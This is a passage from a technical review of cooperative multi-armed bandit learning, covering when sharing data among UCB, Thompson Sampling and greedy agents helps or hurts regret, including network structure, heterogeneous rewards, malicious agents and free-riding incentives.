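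Sharing data about the best arm nearly triples regret, to slightly more than the 50 per agent that choosing at random would produce. The harm shrinks in longer runs. After 100,000 rounds, the same calculation gives a regret of 112 for agents who share data about the best arm and 94 for agents who share nothing.

Agents can't follow the rule in the bottom row exactly, because they would have to know which arm is inferior. ComEx approximates it by sharing only exploratory pulls, but its regret bound is of the same order as full sharing's.

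The calculation also shows that this defect does not make full sharing worse than isolation. If every agent has d neighbours and shares everything with them, each pulls the inferior arm about

ln t / (√(d+1)·Δ + √(ln t / n_1))²

times, where n_1 is the number of times it has pulled the best arm itself. This falls with every added neighbour. The shrinking bonus therefore can't explain a result in *A Decentralized Communication Policy for Multi Agent Multi Armed Bandit Problems* (2019), where the regret of UCB agents fell as the graph gained links and then rose again past a certain connectivity. One possible cause is that well-connected UCB agents have nearly the same data, so they may all pull the same inferior arm in the same round and collect more rewards from it than they need.

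### Does posterior sampling have the same defect?

The 2020 theorem covers only UCB. The answer for Thompson Sampling below is an inference from how the posteriors work, not a published result.

With two arms, the defect disappears. Suppose both posteriors are Gaussian and centred on the true means, with standard deviations s_1 for the best arm and s_2 for the other. The agent pulls the inferior arm if its draw is higher, which happens with probability Φ(−Δ / √(s_1² + s_2²)), where Δ is the gap between the means and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Under UCB, a large bonus always favours the arm that has it, but here a wide posterior for the best arm adds noise to the comparison, so more data about that arm always reduces mistakes. If the gap and both standard deviations are 0.1, the agent picks the inferior arm 24% of the time. If neighbours' data then reveals the best arm's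 mean exactly, this falls to 16%.

With many arms, the defect can return early in a run. For example, an agent might face one Gaussian arm of mean 0.5 and sixteen of mean 0.1, all with variance 1. After about six rewards from each arm, each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the agent picks the best arm about 25% of the time. If it learned the best arm's mean exactly, this would drop to 6%. The sixteen worse arms have wide posteriors, so at least one of their draws usually lands above 0.5, and the best arm wins mainly when its own draw is also high. That can't happen when the agent knows the best arm's mean exactly, because the draw is then always 0.5.

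The phase in which data about the best arm alone would hurt is short. With 25 rewards from each arm, knowing the best arm's mean exactly raises the agent's chance of picking it from about 58% to 69%. Agents who average posteriors also share data about every arm. Increasing the rewards per arm from six to 25 raises the chance of picking the best arm from 25% to 58%, so full sharing should help even in this phase.

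### Greedy agents with a shared history

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who read online reviews as a sequence of agents who each pull the arm that looks best. Each agent sees every earlier choice and reward, then chooses one of two arms once.

The group can get stuck on the worse arm. Suppose the arms have means 0.5 and 0.4 and the record starts with one reward from each. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the better arm's reward is 0 and the worse arm's is 1. The worse arm's average then always stays above the better arm's average of 0, so nobody ever tries the better arm again.

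If 64 greedy agents pooled all their data from this start and played for 10,000 rounds, each would have an expected regret of at least 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200. The leading term of an isolated Thompson Sampling agent's regret is about 46. A greedy agent alone with the same two rewards would get stuck just as often, so pooling doesn't cause the failure. But it doesn't prevent it either, and it makes all the agents get stuck together.

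It was already known that agents can get stuck on the worse arm when they start with only one reward per arm. Banihashem and colleagues proved that this can also happen with many starting rewards, and for a wide class of agents that are not strictly greedy. These agents may judge an arm by any value inside a confidence interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − e^(−2η). If η stays fixed as the number of agents T grows, then with probability at least e^(−O(η)) all but a few agents choose the worse arm, and regret grows in proportion to T. For exactly greedy agents, the probability of failure scales with the gap between the arms, and pessimistic agents do no better.

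Under this theorem, even fairly cautious agents have a constant chance of settling on the worse arm. This includes agents whose intervals contain the truth 98% of the time, which corresponds to η = 2. Avoiding that constant chance requires η to grow like ln T, which is about 9 for T = 10,000. UCB1 and Thompson Sampling both fall at that cautious extreme. A Thompson Sampling agent whose posteriors are too narrow, as in early overcounting, behaves somewhat more like a greedy agent.

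A few agents who explore can keep regret low for the whole group. If a fraction q of the agents always use the top of their interval, regret is at most of order T·e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q. With η near ln T, these explorers alone keep regret logarithmic, because everyone can see their results. Agents might not volunteer to explore, though, since they could free-ride on the results of those who do.

### Short bursts of exploration are not enough

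A customer who shops several times has a reason to experiment, since what they learn on the first visit helps on the next. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) asked whether such small amounts of exploration add up. Each agent in their model makes m consecutive decisions and chooses the best plan for those m rounds, given the full record so far. Trying an arm carries a small penalty, and agents may skip a round. Their examples include people who try several prompts on an AI system and share their experience.

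For every fixed number of rounds m and every choice of the model's priors and costs, the group gives up on the better arm with positive probability, and Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the number of agents. This holds whether agents care about the sum, maximum or minimum of their rewards. Once an arm looks bad enough, trying it isn't worthwhile for an agent with only m rounds. The next agent has the same information and makes the same choice, so the group learns nothing more about that arm.

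Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins point out that agents who live forever and act in parallel can't fail in this way, because each could eventually find the best arm alone. Whether sharing can go wrong therefore depends partly on how long each agent runs. Their proofs also require every agent to see the whole record. They list partly visible records as an open question even for m = 1, so most of the evidence on greedy agents on a graph comes from simulations.

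### Sparse networks of greedy scientists

Philosophers of science have run many of these simulations, with scientists as the agents and rival theories or treatments as the arms. Zollman (2007) used a model that the economists Bala and Goyal introduced in 1998. Every scientist knows that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B succeeds with probability 0.501 or 0.499, and each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In each round, every scientist tries the treatment they prefer 1,000 times, sees the results of their neighbours on the graph, and updates by Bayes' rule. If all of them prefer A, nobody collects any more data on B, and the group keeps using A even if B is better.

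Zollman found that sparse networks reached the truth more often than dense ones, but took longer. On a complete graph, everyone sees a run of bad luck with B at once, and it can lead them all to abandon B. On a ring, only two neighbours see it, and scientists elsewhere keep testing B until further results correct the mistaken impression.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. They found the effect only when learning is hard: few scientists, few trials per round, and treatments that are nearly equal. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage falls below 2% once B succeeds with probability 0.51, and disappears from 0.525 upwards. The effect never reversed, but elsewhere a sparse network only slowed the group down. Their largest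 test with B at 0.501 had 100 scientists:

| Network | Runs that reached the truth | Average rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.12% | 20 |
| Ring | 100% | 1,977 |

Measured by regret, the ring looks worse than this table suggests. A scientist stuck on A loses 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per round, so each scientist on the complete network loses an average of 0.0088 per round to failures. Suppose a tenth of the scientists on the ring use A on average until the group agrees. Scientists on the ring then lose an average of about 198 each before agreement, and those on the complete network take over 22,000 rounds to lose as much.

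The Zollman effect compares dense networks with sparse ones, so it also doesn't show that sharing is worse than learning alone. An isolated scientist whose starting belief favours A would use A forever and learn nothing about B. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of isolated scientists would do this, whereas the complete network above settles on A in fewer than one run in a hundred.

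Later work supports a limited version of the effect. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated groups whose contacts change over time and found wrong consensus only on the complete network and only for harder problems. The groups with changing contacts were less likely to reach the truth than most of the fixed networks used for comparison. Wu and O'Connor (2021) argue that a scientific community needs a period in which its members pursue different options, but that taking too long to agree on the successful one afterward is also harmful.

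### What changes when the agents explore

Zollman's scientists are all greedy, but Kummerfeld and Zollman studied a version in which each of eight agents usually picks the arm with the best record and tries the other with a fixed probability ε. The worse arm always pays 0, and the better one pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9. The ring earned more than the complete graph when ε was small, but the order reversed as ε rose.

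Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with ε = 0.05, where the ring did better, and ε = 0.35, where the complete graph did better. Both differences shrank when the better arm was easier to recognise. They argue that cutting links is an odd remedy when good data is scarce, and that a group does better if its members share everything and keep testing both options. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compared five ways to avoid settling too early, including sparser networks, stronger prior beliefs and adaptive learning methods. Sparser networks were not the only method that improved accuracy, and the gains often used a lot of resources.

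A fixed ε is a wasteful remedy, because an agent that tries the other arm 35% of the time keeps losing reward at that rate after it has found the better arm. Thompson Sampling explores less as its posteriors narrow, and independent draws keep agents on a complete graph from all moving to one arm at once.

No published test seems to have put Thompson Sampling agents into Zollman's model, but the regret bounds suggest that they would benefit from sharing data. Suppose the success rates are 0.5 and 0.501 and the agents know neither, as in the version in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018). Each agent makes ten million pulls, or 10,000 rounds of 1,000. The divergence between the arms is about 0.000002, so by the Lai–Robbins formula an isolated agent needs about 8 million pulls of the worse arm and would still be exploring when the run ended. Ten agents who pooled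 their data would need about 9.2 million between them, or 0.92 million each. Thompson Sampling agents should therefore gain most from communication on the same hard problems where greedy agents do better with less of it.

Experiments with people and other models give similar results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and describes a recurring pattern in which the same network can help or hinder its members, depending on how they use what they learn from others. It cites a study by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which people who communicated now and then did better than people in constant contact, because the breaks restored independent exploration.

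### Seeing choices but not rewards

In all these models, agents see their neighbours' results, but they may also care about what their neighbours choose. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, an agent adds k·(a − b) to an arm's expected payoff, where a is the number of neighbours who chose that arm in the last round, b is the number who chose the other, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. Although the agents share all their data honestly, conformity generally made it harder for the group to agree on the better arm, and on some networks the agents stayed permanently divided.

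Agents have even less information if they see only one another's choices. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, studies agents who try to identify an unknown state of the world. In each period, every agent receives a private signal about the state, sees what its neighbours did in the previous period, and acts. The chance of a wrong action in period t shrinks roughly as e^(−rt), where r is the agent's learning rate. Brandl proves that the slowest agent's rate has an upper limit that depends only on how informative each agent's own signals are, regardless of the number of agents, the network or the agents' strategies.

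The limit comes from a conflict between acting well and informing others. To make mistakes very rarely, an agent must follow its neighbours when they all agree, even if its own signals point the other way. But then its actions no longer reveal its signals. If every agent is too reluctant to go against the majority, then with positive probability they all take the wrong action forever. This is worse than learning alone, because an agent who relies on its own signals always finds the truth eventually.

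Sensible strategies avoid this and can let agents learn faster than they would alone. In Brandl's strategy for a complete network, each agent follows its own signals when they clearly favour one state and otherwise copies the previous period's most popular action. With enough agents, this brings everyone arbitrarily close to the limit.

In big networks, the limit causes a large loss of information. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, had proved a version of the limit for rational agents in equilibrium. In their example, each signal is right with probability 0.9, and an isolated agent's chance of error shrinks by about 40% per period in the long run. A thousand agents who pooled their signals would learn a thousand times as fast as one alone, but agents who see only actions learn at most ten times as fast, so at least 99% of the information in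 the signals is lost. The loss seems to start early. In their calculation for agents on a line, the agents were right less often in each of the first ten periods than members of a group of five who shared their signals.

These theorems do not carry over directly to bandits. In their setting, signals arrive whatever the agents do, so nobody has to explore, and the results concern how fast mistakes become rare, not regret. The conflict behind the limit exists only because agents have no way to communicate except through their actions. A bandit agent that sends rewards or posteriors can pull the best arm and still tell its neighbours everything it has learned.

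It also matters whether agents forward the data they receive. Brandl also considers rational agents who see their direct neighbours' signals as well as their actions. In equilibrium, their learning rate is still limited, now by the size of the largest neighbourhood, so adding agents further away does not raise the limit. Gossip averaging and message passing avoid this limit because they pass data beyond direct neighbours. Copying is not harmful in itself, since QuACK's followers copy every choice the leader makes but also send back their rewards.

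## What happens when agents differ, lie or shirk?

The gains from cooperation so far depend on three assumptions: each arm has the same mean for every agent, all messages are true, and every agent does its share of the exploring. Honest agents with the same arm means can still mislead one another if they explore too little, but Thompson Sampling mostly avoids that problem. It offers no comparable protection against neighbours who lie or whose rewards differ from the agent's own.

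### Two agents with different best arms

Suppose arm A has mean 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.2 for agent 2, while arm B has mean 0.5 for both. The agents merge posteriors with equal weights and square the likelihood, as Lalitha and Goldsmith prescribe for a network of two. After every merge, both agents hold the same posterior, which counts each reward from either agent once.

The two agents have identical posteriors, so they pull each arm equally often on average, and each supplies half of the data on arm A. The shared estimate of arm A approaches 0.55, the average of agent 1's mean of 0.9 and agent 2's mean of 0.2, while the estimate of arm B approaches 0.5. Both agents settle on arm A, and agent 2 then loses 0.3 in every round. More data only concentrates the posterior around 0.55, which is not arm A's mean for either agent.

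Agent 1 ends up on its best arm, but merging hurts it too, because it shrinks the gap the agent has to detect from 0.4 to 0.05. The next table estimates regret over 10,000 rounds for two goals, using the Lai–Robbins formula.

| Goal | Agent | Isolated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own best arm | 1 | 7 | 394 |
| Each agent's own best arm | 2 | 14 | 2,704 |
| The arm that is best on average | 1 | 1 | 49 |
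| The arm that is best on average | 2 | 498 | 49 |

If both agents instead want the arm with the highest mean reward averaged across them, cooperation beats learning alone. Arm A is then the right choice for both, but agent 2 never discovers this on its own because its rewards favour arm B.

In this case, the merged posterior suits the common goal only because both agents pull each arm equally often. On a sparse graph, the agents' posteriors differ, and the agent that pulls an arm most has the most influence on the estimate of that arm.

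### When each agent wants its own best arm

Wang, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Thompson Sampling for Robust Transfer in Multi-Task Bandits*, analyse agents whose means for the same arm differ by at most a known amount ε. Each agent keeps two Gaussian posteriors per arm, one based on its own rewards and one on everyone's. It adds ε to the pooled average so that it does not underrate an arm that is better for it than for the others. The agent samples from the pooled posterior until it has pulled the arm about ln T/ε² times itself, and from its own posterior after that. The pooled posterior is narrow but biased, so it is most useful while the agent has little data of its own.

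Sharing helps with arms that are clearly bad for every agent. Gaps differ between agents by at most 2ε, so an arm with a gap above 10ε for one agent has a gap above 8ε for all of them. For such arms, the regret bound is N times lower than for isolated agents, but for all other arms it is no lower. Gaps cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees a gain only if ε is below 0.1. In the two-agent example, ε is 0.7, and each agent would drop the pooled posterior after roughly 20 pulls of an arm, ignoring constants.

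The agents must know ε. An earlier lower bound cited by Wang and colleagues shows that if the agents don't know ε, no algorithm with sublinear regret can exploit sharing for every possible value of it. Learning alone is therefore safer for agents that don't know how similar they are.

This is the clearest result for Thompson Sampling when agents have different rewards, but every agent hears from all the others, so there is no communication graph. The bound also includes a term of N·K per agent before constants, or 1,088 for 64 agents and 17 arms, so it does not establish a gain in short runs. In simulations on synthetic data, isolated Thompson Sampling often beat an earlier sharing algorithm based on UCB, and the new algorithm beat both.

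### When all agents want the same arm

If the agents want the arm that is best on average, they have to communicate. Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, study a hard version of this problem, in which an adversary fixes every agent's losses in advance and can change them from round to round. Without communication, regret in proportion to T is unavoidable. With gossip averaging, every agent's regret is of order

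√((1/√ρ + K/N) · T),

up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the spectral gap. A matching lower bound shows that no gossip algorithm can do better in general. Adding agents shrinks K/N but not 1/√ρ, which comes from the time that averaging needs.

On a ring of 64 agents with 17 arms, 1/√ρ is about 17.7 and K/N is 0.27, so the expression gives 424 at T = 10,000, compared with 113 on a complete graph. If all agents had the same losses, each could achieve regret of about √(KT) = 412 alone, so gossip on this ring would bring no gain by these figures, which leave out constants and logarithms. Learning alone is not an option when losses differ across agents.

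Like DDUCB, their method works in stages and uses only data that has already mixed. Agents keep their choice probabilities fixed within each stage. The method can wrap around any algorithm that tolerates adversarial losses and delay. Thompson Sampling is not known to qualify, because its usual guarantees assume fixed reward distributions.

Differences between agents add less regret when the agents form clusters. Xu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models*, assume that agents in the same cluster have the same means, and that links within a cluster appear with a different probability from links between clusters. Their UCB algorithm first combines estimates within each cluster to reduce noise, then combines the clusters' estimates. The group regret bound is of order ln T and grows with the number of clusters, whereas an earlier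 bound for agents who all differ grows with N². In experiments, regret was more than two-thirds lower than with existing methods. If the agents don't know their clusters, the algorithm infers them from the rewards. Other work on clustered bandits more often tries to find each agent's own best arm.

*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) also lets the means change over time. It focuses on cases where agents' own rewards change often but the best common arm changes rarely. Each agent's estimate gets the same weight in the average, so an agent that pulls an arm often doesn't dominate. As of late 2026, no result for the common-arm goal seems to cover Thompson Sampling.

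### When agents can pull different arms

Agents may also differ in which arms they can pull. In *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (Makridis and Charalambous, 2026), each arm has the same mean for every agent, but each agent has its own list of available arms, and links may carry messages in only one direction. The paper splits an agent's loss into the part caused by its limited list and the part that learning can reduce, which is measured against the best arm on that list. Suppose three arms have means 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and agent 2 can pull only the last two. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected reward is at least 4,000 below that of the best arm overall, whatever it learns.

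Makridis and Charalambous prove that a UCB algorithm gives every agent logarithmic regret of this second kind. An isolated agent can pull every arm it needs to compare, so isolated Thompson Sampling also has logarithmic regret here, although they call cooperation essential. Sharing can still be unusually valuable. If agent 1 can pull the first two arms, the arm of mean 0.5 is inferior for agent 1 but the best one available to agent 2. Agent 2 pulls it almost all the time without adding to its own regret, and agent 1 can use that data to avoid most of the exploring.

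Extending this to averaged posteriors is harder when links are one-way, because averaging then leaves some agents with a larger share of the network's totals than others. The UCB algorithm cancels this distortion in its mean estimates by dividing an arm's reward total by its pull count. A posterior's width depends on the pull count itself, so it would still be distorted.

### What one liar can do to averaged posteriors

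The posterior merge uses whatever numbers a neighbour sends. Suppose the best arm has mean 0.5 and one of 64 agents on a complete graph sends α = 64 million for an arm of mean 0.1. After one merge, every agent's α for that arm is a million too high, and they all start pulling it. The 63 honest agents need about 1.25 million pulls to bring the estimate down to 0.5, which takes almost 20,000 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, each of them has a regret of 4,000, against about 160 for an isolated agent in the 17-arm instance.

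Rejecting impossible counts, those above N times the number of rounds, would not stop a liar who claims one success with the bad arm in every round. The honest agents must then pull that arm about 1.25 times per round in total to keep its estimate down to 0.5. Each honest agent loses about 79 over 10,000 rounds, and this loss grows in proportion to T. An isolated agent exploring the same arm loses 10.

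This calculation agrees with a warning from Hu and colleagues, who list averaging posteriors among the gossip methods in which a small amount of corruption can cause linear regret.

### Blocking bad advice

Agents can limit the damage from malicious agents by exchanging recommendations instead of statistics. In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020), each honest agent explores a small share of the arms plus those that others recommend, and temporarily ignores any agent whose recommendation turns out badly. The waiting times grow so fast that, once the honest agents know the best arm, a malicious agent can recommend bad arms only at about times T^(1/K), T^(2/K), T^(4/K) and so on.

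Exploring a bad arm until time t adds regret on the order of ln t/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. The late recommendations therefore add 1/K, 2/K, 4/K and so on times ln T/Δ, for a total of less than 2 ln T/Δ. Before time T^(1/K), a malicious agent may cause all K arms to be explored, but each adds only ln T/(K·Δ), so together they add about as much regret as one arm explored for the full run.

On a complete graph with m malicious agents, each honest agent's regret is then of order (m + K/N)·ln T/Δ, where K is the number of arms and N the number of honest agents. An isolated agent's regret is of order K·ln T/Δ, so cooperation reduces regret if m is small compared with K. With 17 arms, 64 honest agents and three malicious ones, the factor multiplying ln T/Δ is about 3.3 for a cooperating agent and 17 for an isolated one.

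The same algorithm can fail badly on a line. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, proved that honest agents there can have nearly linear regret until a time doubly exponential in K and N. This happens because honest agents block one another. Early in a run, an honest agent may recommend the best arm it knows, which looks bad to a neighbour who knows a better one. By the time the first agent learns of the best arm, the neighbour has already blocked that agent. On a complete graph the neighbour would hear about the arm from another agent, but on a line there may be no other route.

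The delay can become so long because a block imposed at time t lasts until about t². If the news meets a new block at each hop, starting at round 10, it gets past the first hop at about round 100, the second at 10,000, the third at 10^8 and the fourth at 10^16.

The remedy is to block more cautiously. An agent blocks a neighbour only if the recommended arm has done poorly and the agent's choice of best arm has stayed the same for a long time. On any connected undirected graph, agent i's long-run regret is then of order (m_i + K/N)·ln T/Δ, where m_i is the number of malicious agents among its neighbours. In the paper's simulations, isolated UCB agents did better than agents using the older blocking rule. The theorems cover UCB but not Thompson Sampling.

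### Discarding the extremes

An agent that exchanges statistics can ignore the most extreme ones it receives. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) presents a UCB method that does this, with a regret bound no worse than a single agent's. Its total regret is lower than that of agents learning alone if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is a known upper limit on the number of dishonest agents. Rings and grids fail this condition even with f = 1, because it requires four neighbours and agents on a ring or in the corners of a grid have only two.

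Hu and colleagues drop the highest and lowest of the neighbours' averages for each arm and average the rest. Agents use only direct neighbours' data, because a dishonest agent could alter anything it forwards. They must know a limit α, below one half, on the share of their neighbours who lie. The leading part of each honest agent's regret is of order

ln²(NT) / ((1 − 2α)·v) · Σ_k 1/Δ_k,

where v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood among the agent and its neighbours, counting the agent at its centre. The extra logarithm matters in practice. With 64 agents, 10,000 rounds and α = 0.3, this falls below an isolated agent's ln T · Σ_k 1/Δ_k only if v is at least 49, ignoring constants.

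Their experiment with liars fits this estimate. Two agents sent false data, and no honest agent had more than one of them as a neighbour. A strong single-agent algorithm, which each agent ran without messages, did about as well as the robust cooperative one. Hu and colleagues expect a clear gain on larger networks but have not tested this.

When an adversary falsified the rewards, the cooperative algorithm clearly beat both isolated baselines, because an isolated agent has only its own falsified data to learn from. But when other agents may send false messages, learning alone is safer unless agents know how many of their neighbours may lie and have enough honest ones. No robust method for networks with liars seems to cover Thompson Sampling.

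### Why agents let others explore

A selfish agent can send true data and still exploit its neighbours. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tests agents built on language models with a game. In each round an agent either takes a safe reward of 10 or pays 8 to pull an unknown arm, which has the same fixed value for everyone. If that value is equally likely to be 24 or 0, trying the arm yields 4 on average, 6 less than the safe choice. But if the value turns out to be 24, the agent gains an extra 6 in every later round, so an agent alone would try the arm if it had more than two further rounds to play. An agent that expects a neighbour to try the arm can instead take the safe 10 and learn the value from the neighbour's result, but if both wait for each other, neither learns it.

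An agent in a bandit network can benefit greatly from free-riding, because other agents explore for it. According to Barnea and colleagues, who cite a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues, a free-rider's regret need not grow with T.

Manso and Pourbabaee (2026), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, work out how this affects a group. In their smallest model, two agents each choose twice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one, and each sees the other's first result with probability p. Suppose the risky action is good with probability 0.6. A good action pays 1 half the time and −0.5 otherwise, while a bad one always pays −0.5. With both periods weighted equally, their formulas give these combined payoffs.

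| Chance of seeing the other's result | Agents who explore first | Combined expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Just below 2/3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Just above 2/3 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1, if a planner chose for both | 2 | 0.125 |

A better connection can thus make the pair worse off, although never worse than with no connection, because the remaining explorer earns what it would earn alone. In large random networks these sudden drops disappear, and the average payoff rises with connectivity and then levels off. Duan (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms*, is more pessimistic about platforms such as Tripadvisor and Waze, where connecting everyone leads to severe under-exploration. It is hard to introduce payments for exploring on these platforms, so he looks to the design of the communication itself.

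Honest Thompson Sampling agents with selfish neighbours still do better than they would alone. If half of the 64 agents in the 17-arm instance stop exploring and send nothing, the other 32 share the exploration, and with full pooling each has a regret of about 6.9 instead of 3.6. An agent's regret returns to 160 only when it is the only one still exploring.

### Making cooperation worthwhile

Barnea and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on strategic agents, show that access to data can be reward enough. Under their mechanism, called CAOS, every agent in the group does the following in each round:

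1. It compares its expected future reward in the group with what it would expect alone. If the group offers no improvement, the agent leaves for good and stops sharing.
2. Otherwise it pulls the arm that the group's algorithm prescribes and tells the others which arm it pulled.
3. It exchanges rewards only with those who pulled their prescribed arms.
4. It forwards all new rewards to those same agents, so that everyone still in the group has the same data.

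The order of the messages prevents cheating. If agents exchanged rewards first, one of them could pull its favourite arm, collect everyone's results and then leave. Because rewards are exchanged later, an agent that cheats gets no data and has to learn alone. This threat keeps the group cooperating, since no agent gains by breaking the rules while the others follow them.

One guarantee covers the version of Thompson Sampling in which agents share their random numbers and so all pull the same arm. Under CAOS, each agent's Bayesian regret is no worse than if nobody had been selfish, and is at most of order √(KT/N) + K, up to logarithmic factors. For N = 64 agents, K = 17 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, √(KT/N) + K is about 69, compared with 412 for √(KT).

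The strong guarantee requires an algorithm that prescribes the same arm to everyone. In an example from Barnea and colleagues, an algorithm without this property picks one agent at random to do most of the exploring, which gives that agent twice the regret of learning alone. The agent leaves as soon as it finds out, the algorithm picks another, and this repeats until the group dissolves before the first round. Ordinary Thompson Sampling also gives different agents different arms, because they draw their samples independently, so it has only a weaker guarantee.

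CAOS also assumes that agents can verify one another's pulls and rewards, and that each agent can message any other agent directly. On a sparse graph, an agent cannot see directly whether another agent several hops away pulled the prescribed arm. No result seems to extend the mechanism to such networks, or to agents who average posteriors.
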